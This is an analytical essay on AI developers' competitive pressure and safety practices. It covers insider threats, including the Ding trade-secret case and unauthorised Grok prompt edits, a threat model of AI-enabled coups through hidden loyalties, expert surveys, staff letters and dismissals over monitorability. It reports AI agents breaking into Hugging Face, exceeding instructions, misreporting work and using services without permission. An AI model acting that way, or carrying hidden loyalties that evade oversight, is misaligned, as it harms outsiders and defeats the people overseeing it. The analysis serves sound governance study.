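Counting reported cases does not show how often developers cut corners, because employees and companies both report selectively. Employees have a reason to call a journalist about a test they think was too short, but not about one they think was long enough. Companies announce the launches they delay for safety but seldom the ones they rush.

Suppose that developers make 100 release decisions in a year, rushing 10 and taking proper care over the other 90. If half of the rushed decisions leak and companies announce five of the careful ones, the public hears of five rushed decisions and five careful ones. It would hear of the same numbers if developers had rushed 50 decisions and only one in ten of those had leaked.

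There are also fewer independent observations than articles. City AM, The Decoder and Windows Central all draw on the same Financial Times report about testing time, and most coverage of GPT-6.1 Astra draws on one Wall Street Journal report. The Hugging Face case depended less on what OpenAI chose to disclose, because the victim announced the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI could no longer keep the incident quiet, though it could still choose how much to explain.

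Outcomes are also a poor guide. If skipping a test adds a 1% chance of disaster, 99 times out of 100 the disaster does not happen and the shortcut looks reasonable. No one will find out what GPT-6.1 Astra would have done if millions of people had used it. It might have caused serious harm, or only annoyed people by exceeding its instructions.

This bias is easier to avoid when studying late safety reports. Release dates and model cards are public, so a researcher could measure the delay for every major model, including those that nobody complained about. Counting testing days in the same way would require companies to publish when each test began and ended.

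### Whether restraint contradicts the racing account

The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is consistent with most race models, which allow for a developer sometimes holding back while a rival is close. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm slows down even if its rival does not, as long as the danger to its own profits is high enough. After the Hugging Face incident, another accident could have brought OpenAI a court order or a new law, so caution had become more valuable to it on commercial grounds alone.

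OpenAI also gave up fairly little by being cautious. It went without an improvement, but GPT-6 Astra was a strong product, only weeks old and still on sale. Similarly, a company with the best hacking model loses less by restricting access if the customers it turns away cannot buy an equally good one elsewhere. Such a lead could have helped Anthropic in April, although OpenAI followed quickly, which suggests that the lead was short. Restraint would be tested harder if a developer with an ageing product delayed its replacement while rivals took its customers.

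OpenAI may also have expected some restraint from others. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, and Anthropic's, Dario Amodei, had both called for slower development. In a stag hunt, a developer's expectation that its rival will hold back can be enough to make it worthwhile to do the same. But Anthropic's launch on the day of the cancellation shows that the rivals were still competing.

OpenAI reportedly shortened tests in 2025 to keep up with rivals, but in 2026 it cancelled a release despite the competition. The main difference might be the public incident and the threat of law. But the models had also become more capable, and a written rule required OpenAI to slow work on Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The possible Critical rating and the break-in came within weeks of each other, so nobody can separate their effects.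 A similar test failure without hearings or headlines would be more informative.

If the incident was decisive, this kind of restraint is a poor substitute for institutions, because it comes after someone has been harmed and may fade as attention moves on. If the written rule was decisive, the case is better evidence for voluntary frameworks than their critics acknowledge.

### What customers reward

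The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra also supports the objection that the market already rewards safety. Businesses do not want an agent that misreports its work or uses services without permission, and they would blame OpenAI if they got one. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* predicts that customers will notice this kind of failure and pay to avoid it. But customers also want an agent that finishes the job, and the improvement that made GPT-6.1 Astra better at this may have made it harder to control.

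The Hugging Face incident fits the same account but shows where the incentive is weaker. OpenAI's products had protections that its internal test lacked, and the victim was a company outside the test. The difference was partly technical, because the test was meant to measure what the models could do without protection. But that does not explain why monitors were missing, which no customer could have noticed.

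Safety reports fall between these cases. Business customers can read a model card, and some may refuse to buy without one. Yet in 2025 Google, OpenAI and xAI each expected to be able to launch a model without a card, which suggests they did not think many customers would insist on one.

Anthropic's limits on Mythos are the hardest of these decisions to explain by customer demand. The limits mostly protect people whose systems a buyer might attack, and Anthropic turns away some organisations that would have paid. The company may have wanted to protect its reputation or avoid regulation, or its leaders may have thought open sale was wrong. Any of these motives can protect people who are not customers, but a company with less to lose, or with different leaders, might not share them.

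## Misuse by people with privileged access

When Anthropic limits who may use Mythos, it restricts its customers. The limit does nothing about people who already have access because they work for the company or run it. These insiders can misuse AI in three main ways:

- A thief copies a model, or the trade secrets behind it, and takes them elsewhere.
- A tamperer changes how a deployed system behaves without approval.
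- A leader directs the system to private ends, using authority that the company or the state has granted.

Safeguards aimed at outside users mostly act on requests that arrive through the product, so they do not bind a thief, a tamperer or a company leader. The model refuses a request, a second program blocks it, or the company closes the account. A thief would run a stolen model on other computers, where the developer's screening and account rules do not apply. A tamperer works on the system behind the product and does not need to send it requests. A leader can tell staff to run a model without the usual protections. That order may not look odd, because there can be a sound reason for it, as there was when OpenAI disabled its product protections for the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

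US law is also clearer about some insiders than others. In *AI Integrity*, a report on secret tampering with AI models, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) think the Economic Espionage Act clearly applies when a foreign government is involved. In other cases, they expect prosecutors to rely on a computer fraud law. As far as they know, no court has decided whether that law covers an employee who tampers with a model through legitimate access.

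### Linwei Ding and Google's trade secrets

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described the chips, network cards and software that Google's data centres use to train and run large AI models. During the same period, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began setting up another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

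Ding resigned on 26 December 2023. Three days later, Google learned that he had presented himself at an investor conference in Beijing as the chief executive of a Chinese company, according to ABC News' *Ex-Google software engineer charged with stealing AI technology*. By then, 19 months had passed since the first upload. Google also found that a colleague had helped Ding hide his absences from the office.

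In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported on 20 August that the judge had thrown out part of the conviction. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes the ruling, which was based on timing. The espionage counts required proof that Ding knew or intended, when he took the files, that this would benefit the Chinese government. He did not apply to a Chinese state talent programme until late 2023, months after the uploads the jury considered.

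The theft convictions stood. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that on 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. The standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding is appealing against the conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

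The Ding case is good evidence that one employee can take a lot of valuable information over many months. It is weaker evidence about safety measures, because the files concerned computing infrastructure and Ding did not take a model or switch off a safeguard. The likely effect on safety is indirect. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a leader can take more precautions the further ahead it is, and a theft that helps a rival catch up shortens that lead.

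Banerjee and Aarne expect severe legal consequences to deter some insiders, but someone who hopes to run an AI company may see less than a year in prison as a modest risk.

In a more recent case, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 with hiding a recording device in a conference room, according to AP's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*. OpenAI found the device on 30 September, a few days after someone planted it, and dismissed the engineer. The company has seen no sign that the engineer improperly obtained model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), source code or customer data. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case* reports that a judge ordered the engineer to remain in custody, but no court has decided whether the accusation is true. If it is, limits on file access would not have been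 enough, because the target was spoken conversation.

Nobody publishes a count of thefts from AI developers. Mint's *Theft of trade secrets is on the rise* reports about 1,500 federal trade-secret cases across all industries in the United States in 2025, 20% more than the year before. Some of the rise could reflect companies becoming more willing to sue. In one AI case, xAI is suing a former engineer whom it accuses of taking secrets about its chatbot, Grok, to a competitor. Google has responded to such cases by restricting where staff can go in its buildings and which outside software they can use. Staff may not bring their own phones or computers into the rooms it uses for its most sensitive work.

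### Unapproved changes to Grok

Grok answers questions on the social network X and elsewhere. Like most chatbots, it follows a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer writes and the model receives before the user's question. One edit to these instructions can change the answers that millions of people get.

In February 2025, Grok briefly stopped using sources that accused Donald Trump or xAI's founder, Elon Musk, of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, then an engineering lead at xAI, blamed a rogue employee for the instruction to ignore these sources and said the company reversed it as soon as users pointed it out, according to *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’*.

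Three months later, Grok began bringing up claims of violence against white South Africans. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI attributed this to an "unauthorized modification", made at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever made the change bypassed xAI's existing review process for such edits. The company did not disclose who was responsible, according to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025).

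Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts so that the public could comment on every change, add checks to stop employees from editing the prompts without review, and set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock.

Both accounts come from xAI, and outsiders cannot confirm that employees acting alone made the edits. But the company had little to gain from admitting that its review had failed, so the admission is fairly credible. It also means that a written rule requiring review was not enough, because an employee could still make the change without review.

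In both cases the change was conspicuous enough for users to notice. Publishing the instructions should help more with subtle edits, which could otherwise go unnoticed for months. But readers have to trust that the published text is the one in use, and the text does not show changes made by training the model. Outsiders also cannot tell from an odd answer alone what caused it. Grok also questioned the Holocaust death toll that May, and The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had not clarified whether the edit of 14 May was responsible.

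Review by colleagues also doesn't help if the person at the top wants the change. In an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP (*46*, 2025), the researcher Tom Davidson accused Musk of openly altering Grok's prompts to promote political views he likes. If Davidson is right, the owner can adopt as company policy an edit that would count as a breach if an employee made it.

### How AI could help a small group seize power

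Davidson is mainly concerned about a much larger abuse, in which a few people use AI to take over a country. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report he wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar at the research institute Forethought, describes how this could happen. In a military coup, officers seize power by force, while in an executive coup, an elected leader removes the checks on the office one by one, as happened in Venezuela. Davidson told AXRP that established democracies have resisted military coups well but executive coups less well.

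Either kind of coup needs cooperation. Davidson draws on political scientist Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers mostly want to be on the winning side and to avoid fighting one another. Coup leaders therefore try to convince everyone that the rest of the army has already joined them. They can succeed with a minority of the forces if the other soldiers do not know they are the majority.

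AI could reduce this need for cooperation in three ways. The simplest is for a head of state to have the AI systems in the army and civil service built to follow the leader's own instructions. Davidson thinks this might be legal in the United States, where the president is commander-in-chief. Unlike these AI systems, American soldiers feel bound by the constitution and expect their colleagues to feel the same.

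The head of an AI company has no such authority and would need AI systems with hidden loyalties, which appear to serve their users but secretly serve the company's head. Davidson suggests that hidden loyalties in 10% of an automated army might be enough if the other 90% were designed to do nothing during a constitutional crisis.

The remaining route is exclusive access to AI capabilities. A group whose AI is far better than anyone else's could use it to plan a political strategy or design weapons that its opponents cannot match. A company has exclusive access to its own unreleased models by default, whereas a government would first have to take control of a developer's work. Davidson expects a group to use exclusive access mainly to get AI systems loyal to it into important positions, and he is unsure whether exclusive access would be enough without those systems.

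### Why perfect obedience makes this worse

None of these routes requires the AI to malfunction. Each works better the more faithfully the AI does what its controller wants.

People who plan a coup have to give their helpers a reason to take part, and some refuse. Suppose a plan needs 100 people, each independently has a 5% chance of refusing, and a single refusal exposes the plan. The probability that all 100 go along is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If obedient AI does the work of 90 of them, the probability that the remaining ten go along is about 60%. The figures are invented, and real refusals are not independent, because soldiers and officials watch what their colleagues do. Still, much of the protection against coups comes from the number of people who have to agree, and automation reduces that number even if each person remains just as likely to refuse.

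Better alignment, in the narrow sense of obedience to the controller, can therefore help someone stage a coup. Davidson accepts that a president who knew an AI had its own goals would be unwise to give it an army, so the risk of a coup would rise if everyone knew this problem had been solved. But a president who wrongly trusted the AI would also go ahead with a coup, and might then lose control of the country to the AI.

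Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, thinks the same fear might restrain companies. If executives can build an AI that hides its loyalty from everyone else, they have to wonder whether it is hiding something from them too. Even an executive who was 95% confident in the AI would have to give up a comfortable life and accept a 5% chance of handing power to the AI. Davidson replies that executives might trust their own private tests, and that a company already willing to sell the system would see little extra danger. He concedes that a coup would require the company to deploy its AI faster and more widely than it otherwise would, so a company worried about misalignment would hesitate.

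Davidson would prefer AI systems that obey the law and are not loyal to any individual. Filan objects that breaking the law has sometimes done good, as when the American colonies left Britain. Davidson has no settled answer. He points out that whether an automated army acts or does nothing in a constitutional crisis, its designers will have decided in advance which side it helps. Engineers can build an AI that refuses illegal orders, but somebody still has to require that refusal and prevent a leader from ordering a version that obeys them.

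### People, rivals and detection

Coup leaders still need cooperation after they take power. Davidson gives the example of Ghana, where officers who had taken power returned it after discontent spread among the people they needed to run the country. He argues that sufficiently capable AI could replace the workers and officials who might otherwise refuse to cooperate.

How soon it could do so is unclear, and Davidson himself gives a good reason for doubt. A real army would use hundreds of different AI systems in different equipment rather than identical robots, and a company that wanted hidden control would need it across many of them. Military contractors would review the designs, and armed forces already look for foreign spies among their suppliers. He thinks gaining hidden control may be impossible for a company. These obstacles matter less for a head of state, who can openly specify whom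 the equipment obeys.

Rivals might also use their own AI to stop a coup. This works less well if the plotters have much better AI or control the equipment. For example, an opposition party can ask its AI for advice but cannot install it in the government's drones. Rival developers could do more to prevent a coup if governments arranged it beforehand. Davidson suggests that two companies' models could audit each other for hidden loyalties, or that one model could operate a military robot while the other could shut it down.

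Some remedies for racing could make a coup easier. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, developers rush more when there are more of them, and a merger or a single public project can sometimes reduce the danger. But one dominant developer is the worst arrangement for coup risk, because nobody else has comparable AI. Davidson thinks a carefully designed central project could still improve on the present situation, in which company leaders face few checks, but would prefer several regulated developers. A common rule that slows all developers would reduce racing without removing the rivals.

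Plotters also have to avoid detection. This is mainly a problem for companies, because a head of state who works through public orders and new laws has much less to hide. Somebody might test a stored copy of a company's model years later with a better method and find the hidden loyalty. Training also leaves records, and employees talk to friends and move to competitors. In 2025 Davidson thought that AI models behaved too erratically for a company to rely on such a secret, though models have become more dependable since.

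Davidson puts the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10% but calls the number "very made up". In one version of his reasoning, two uncertain steps each have a 40% chance, which gives 16%. He is unsure whether to add the risks from companies and from the government together. He considers the danger greater in China and Russia, where leaders already face fewer checks on their power. Nobody can test these figures, since no AI-enabled coup has occurred. His argument is more useful for identifying what would have to go wrong than for estimating the odds. For example, a government might deploy military AI that obeys a single person.

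### Which insiders security standards cover

Security specialists distinguish confidentiality (keeping information secret) from integrity (keeping a system free of unauthorised changes). Banerjee and Aarne explain that RAND's report *Securing AI Model Weights* provides a framework for confidentiality, which developers have only partly implemented. They find no equivalent for integrity that defines security levels or gives concrete guidance. A developer could therefore be well protected against theft but still vulnerable to tampering.

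Even for theft, a company has to decide which insiders to defend against. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard has covered fewer kinds of insiders since May 2025, and the company's current policy appears to keep that narrower scope as the minimum. One practical argument for such limits is that some engineers need broad access to do their jobs and strict controls slow everyone down. But the people a standard leaves out may be those who could do the most damage. Anthropic aims to have AI search its development records for suspicious behaviour, which could cover more of these people if the company succeeds.

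Banerjee and Aarne judge insider attacks on integrity to be moderately likely, but less likely than attacks by foreign states. They name two groups to watch. Researchers and engineers who train models work directly with the data and weights, and their actions attract less attention than an executive's. Executives can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence the reviews that are supposed to catch them. They cite Volkswagen, Enron and the blood-testing company Theranos as warnings about concentrated power without accountability. These cases support the general point about executives, though none involved an AI system.

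### Controls on staff and on leaders

Organisations have long used a few basic controls against dishonest staff. Separation of duties prevents any one person from handling every step, so the engineer who writes a change is not the one who deploys it. Davidson recommends a version of this for AI, in which the team that trains a model cannot see how another team will test it. Two-person approval requires a second employee to consent to a sensitive action. Logs record who did what, and are most useful if staff cannot alter them and someone outside the organisation can read them.

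| Control | Thief | Tamperer | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated duties | Limits what one person can take | Makes it hard to act alone | Weak, since a leader can reassign duties |
| Two-person approval | Strong for any copying that needs approval | Strong unless two people collude | Weak if the second person reports to the leader |
| Logs that outsiders can read | Help to catch the thief | Help to catch the tamperer | Useful if the leader cannot alter or withhold them |
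| Published system instructions | No effect | Reveal edits to the instructions | Reveal edits to the instructions |
| Board oversight | Indirect | Indirect | Strong if the board is informed and independent |

Two-person approval shows why most of these controls work less well against more senior staff. If 200 employees can each change a system alone, and one employee in 1,000 would misuse that power, there is an 18% chance that at least one of the 200 would. If a change needs approval from a colleague chosen at random, and honest colleagues always notice and refuse a bad change, a dishonest employee's request succeeds only about once in 1,000 attempts. A chief executive who can choose the approver, or dismiss one who refuses, is much more likely to get a bad change approved.

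A control can therefore constrain a leader only if the people who operate it do not depend on that leader for their jobs. A board can meet this condition, but it gets most of its information from executives and has little power over a founder who controls the votes to elect its members. At OpenAI, the protection against leaders who overrule the safety group depends on how independent the board's oversight committee is. Filan also suggests legal protection for whistleblowers, and Davidson suggests monitoring how companies and governments use large amounts of computing power. Such monitoring could reveal a leader's private project even if every employee involved had official permission.

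Banerjee and Aarne want US intelligence agencies to test developers' security and a government standards body to write voluntary guidance on protecting models from tampering. They argue that market incentives alone are unlikely to get the necessary work funded. Government testers could be a check on a company's chief executive because they would not depend on that person, but they would be a much weaker check on a president, who has authority over their agencies. Checking a president requires people the president cannot dismiss, such as judges and legislators, and developers that are free to refuse an order to build AI loyal to one person.

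## What staff and experts say

A board or a court can restrain a company's leaders only if it knows what they are doing, and it often depends on staff for that information. Surveys of experts give a broader but less direct view. Both kinds of evidence come from people who chose to speak, and these people may differ from those who did not.

### A survey of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, which repeats a survey after showing participants one another's answers and reasons. The 272 participants came from 37 countries. Each needed either two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. The researchers recruited them through a database, referrals, professional networks and a self-nomination form. Of the 826 people invited from the database or by referral,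 20% completed the survey.

The experts considered 24 kinds of risk over three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk in their own field, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause within five years. They did this once assuming no new measures against AI risks, and once assuming that organisations and governments made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. The top level of harm, catastrophic, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or something comparable.

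One risk was "competitive dynamics", meaning a race between developers or states that makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. It tied for the highest average severity:

| Risk | Average severity (out of 5) | Chance of catastrophe | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
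| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The severity scores are too close together for the order to mean much. The last two columns are more informative. The experts thought pragmatic measures would cut the chance of catastrophe from competition by 58%, compared with about 43% for dangerous capabilities and for weapons. This suggests they consider racing relatively easy to reduce, which supports the case for institutions. But each expert had to imagine what the measures would be, and the survey did not ask which ones would work.

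The experts also disagreed widely. The 95% confidence interval for the 16.6% average runs from 12.0% to 21.6%. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk, so an interval this wide implies a standard deviation of roughly 14 to 31 percentage points among individual estimates. When all the experts picked their three greatest concerns from the full list, competitive dynamics was not among the five most common choices. People who study racing may think it more dangerous than their colleagues do.

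Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that worried people may be more likely to volunteer for the survey, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. The survey cannot test whether racing makes developers less careful, because its definition of competitive dynamics assumes that it does. Saeri and colleagues conclude that voluntary action by developers is not enough, but they support this partly by citing the race models of Armstrong and colleagues and Askell and colleagues, so their conclusion is not independent of those models.

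### The Pacing the Frontier letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in, employees of frontier developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They added that society may need more time, but that companies and countries are "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

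A first-day copy of the signatory list, saved by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The total reached 1,324 by early August, according to the software developer Simon Willison, and later rose to 1,386.

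Estimates of the share of staff who signed the open letter depend on who counts as staff. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a commentary by thezvi, cites figures from Andrew Trask, who compared early signatures with the number of employees listed on LinkedIn. He found that 4% had signed across three companies: 9.8% at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google's AI division. Jasmine Wang, a signatory then at OpenAI, later guessed that the 1,386 signatories were about 8–10% of all frontier staff, thezvi reports. That implies a workforce of about 14,000 to 17,000, whereas Trask counted more than 26,000 people at three companies alone. Wang may have had a narrower group in mind. On either estimate, at least nine in ten employees did not sign, but some may never have seen the letter or may have avoided signing anything political.

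Most of the signatories also worked at companies that supported the letter, so signing it was not an act of dissent there. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The wording was mild enough to attract people who disagree about the danger. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, criticised it for playing down the risk of extinction.

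The comments that 70 signatories added are more specific about competition. Jon Wolverton, an engineer at Google, wrote that developers seem "constrained by competition to minimize their work on catastrophic risks". Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the present pace was dangerous, but had seen it pressure companies to cut corners. These comments are good evidence that some staff feel the pressure, but neither employee identifies a particular test that a company shortened or a safeguard that it dropped.

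### Two resignations in 2026

In May 2024 Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling highly capable AI, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counts eight people known for their concern about safety who left around that time, including two whom OpenAI reportedly dismissed for leaking. According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the company had much more to do, and its president, Greg Brockman, said it was willing to delay releases.

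Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 after three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly", he wrote in posts quoted in Outlook Business' *AI Firms Gambling With Our Lives*. He said that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed how much was at stake. People at Anthropic had, he said, but they believed that nobody else would act responsibly and that they therefore had to get there first.

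Coxon gained little financially from speaking out, since he left after four months, before his shares in Anthropic vested. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, but he feared that it would have to as the pressure grew. His testimony is therefore strong evidence of what some people at Anthropic believe about their rivals, but weak evidence that the company had already cut corners. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and stayed, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

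David Robinson, who announced his resignation from OpenAI in early October, had helped draft its Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches, according to NDTV Profit's *Inside OpenAI's Latest Safety Lead Exit*. In an essay in The Atlantic, he objected to OpenAI's practice of releasing systems, finding their faults and then strengthening the safeguards, because it lets failures happen and they could become more serious. He wanted companies to learn from fields such as nuclear engineering and aviation. He also wanted new science to show that models will behave safely when nobody is watching, before anyone builds much more capable ones.

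OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds back models when necessary. It also pointed to more work with external evaluators and better monitoring, as Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'* reports. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra a few days earlier supports this reply. But Robinson's criticism could still be correct, because a company that stops a model when it fails tests can still rely too much on finding problems late.

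The two resignations also suggest different remedies. Coxon blamed a race and called for agreements between companies. Robinson put more weight on overconfidence, which an agreement on speed would not fix, because an overconfident company could take too little care even if it had no rivals.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident. All three wanted developers to preserve monitorability, people's ability to follow a model's reasoning by reading what it writes before answering.

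OpenAI's Astra model can do more of its reasoning without writing anything. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* explains that it sends some information back through earlier layers of the network before producing each word or part of a word. This seems to make the model more capable and cheaper to run, but OpenAI's safety report on Astra describes a substantial decrease in how well it can be monitored. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that its models still do less than twice as many steps between written words as GPT-4 did. A developer that gives up this design could be left with a less capable model that is more expensive to run than its rivals' models, which may be why both OpenAI and the dismissed researchers want an industry-wide commitment.

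On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported on Astra's design, and OpenAI later began looking for the source. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, describes what followed. Security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators. OpenAI dismissed all three a week later.

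| | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for dismissal | They broke clear rules on sensitive information more than once. Raising safety concerns had nothing to do with it. | The stated reasons were pretexts. OpenAI punished them for outspokenness on safety or for working with outsiders. |
| Contact with outsiders | Many staff work with safety organisations. OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but this was not the only reason. | Talking to METR was Korbak's job. Balesni had permission to talk to Greenblatt and removed company secrets first. |
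| An executive's email | OpenAI had no problem with Wang's access in itself. | OpenAI gave Wang access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it at once. |
| Confidential information | An investigation found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers describe. | They never gave confidential information to outsiders and were not The Information's source. |
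| Explanation | The company generally keeps employment matters private. | OpenAI gave them no written explanation. |

The accounts come from the Journal's report, the researchers' public posts and letter, and statements in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) and ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026). Greenblatt also denies leaking to The Information.

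Nobody outside OpenAI can yet tell which account is right. The company gave each researcher a different reason, which is consistent with each having broken a different rule, but also with the company having looked for pretexts. As Understanding AI points out, a company that had retaliated would have good reason to deny it. The researchers have reputations to protect, and OpenAI may have legal reasons for keeping evidence about former staff private.

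*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked OpenAI on 29 October what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, and set a deadline of 13 November. It would also help to know whether colleagues who used Signal in the same way kept their jobs.

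The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to withdraw from outside assessment. OpenAI said it remained committed to outside assessment, and later in October announced that it had run a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood worked inside the company. METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share.

### What staff know and who speaks

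Published policies and safety reports describe what a company decided, but rarely who objected or what answer they received. In one example from the House letter, two employees reportedly warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. The lawmakers took this account from The New York Times and noted that OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings in its reply to an earlier letter.

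If the report is accurate, it is evidence that the missing monitors were not an honest misjudgement. An executive who hears a warning and puts the launch date first is cutting corners. Whether this was also racing depends on why the date mattered so much, which the people who set it are best placed to explain.

Staff can also compare what leaders say in public and in private. Yeni Safak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* reports Coxon's claim that many executives choose careful words for the press but express fear to colleagues. Outsiders cannot check private conversations, so such a claim is more credible if several people who were present independently describe the same conversation.

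Testimony has the same bias as case reports. People who think a company is careful seldom resign in public to say so, which makes companies look worse than they are. But people who are alarmed may also stay silent to protect a job, unvested shares or a work visa, which makes companies look better, and nobody knows which effect is larger. What staff know also depends on their job, since a researcher who works on monitoring sees the gaps in it but may not know about a safeguard that another team runs.

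These statements also come from fewer people than it seems. Coxon, Wang, Leike and Hubinger all signed the pacing letter and made statements of their own, so counting both counts them twice. The sources also influence one another. Coxon told the Journal that the outside report on the Hugging Face incident had shaken him, and he resigned days after it was published.

After the dismissals, it may be harder to tell whether a drop in complaints from OpenAI's staff means that the company has become safer or that staff are more afraid to speak up. Korbak said that former colleagues were now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outsiders. The researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside organisations, a step that would help whichever account of the dismissals is true.

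### Whether concerned staff should leave

On 8 October the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, which urges safety-minded staff to resign. People who leave can speak more freely, and they stop contributing to work they consider dangerous. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that Robinson thought about staying to change OpenAI's culture but found this nearly impossible because everything moved so fast.

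The case for staying is that somebody has to operate the safeguards. Saachi Jain signed the pacing letter and stayed at OpenAI as head of safety, where she publicly explained the decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. Korbak could press for the outside investigators to have more access because he worked there. If everyone like them left, the remaining staff would be less likely to object to a shortened test or to tell anyone about it. Former employees' knowledge also goes out of date within months because developers change their models and procedures often.

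Whether staying or resigning does more good depends on how much influence a person has. An employee who can stop a release, or whose objection reaches the board, gives up much more by leaving than one whose warnings executives ignore. The departures of 2024 do not settle the question. Robinson's complaints two years later resemble Leike's, which may mean that resignations achieve little, or that OpenAI became less careful because those people had left.

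### Whether talk of a race can create one

Much of this testimony repeats the idea that developers are in a race they cannot leave, and some scholars think that repeating it is dangerous. Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that describing AI as a race can do harm even if no race is under way, because it makes others feel threatened and makes cooperation look naive. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), ÓhÉigeartaigh disputes the common claim that the United States and China are racing to superintelligence, and warns that acting on this claim could make it true.

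The stag hunt shows how this could happen. In the earlier example, a developer does better by testing only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to test. At 80%, testing is worth 2.6 and skipping is worth 2.4. If speeches and news reports lead the developer to believe the chance is only 60%, testing is worth 2.2 and skipping is worth 2.3, so it skips. Its rival sees this and does the same, and both conclude that the warnings were right. In a prisoner's dilemma, such talk would not change either developer's choice. The critique is therefore strongest if developers would prefer to be careful together.

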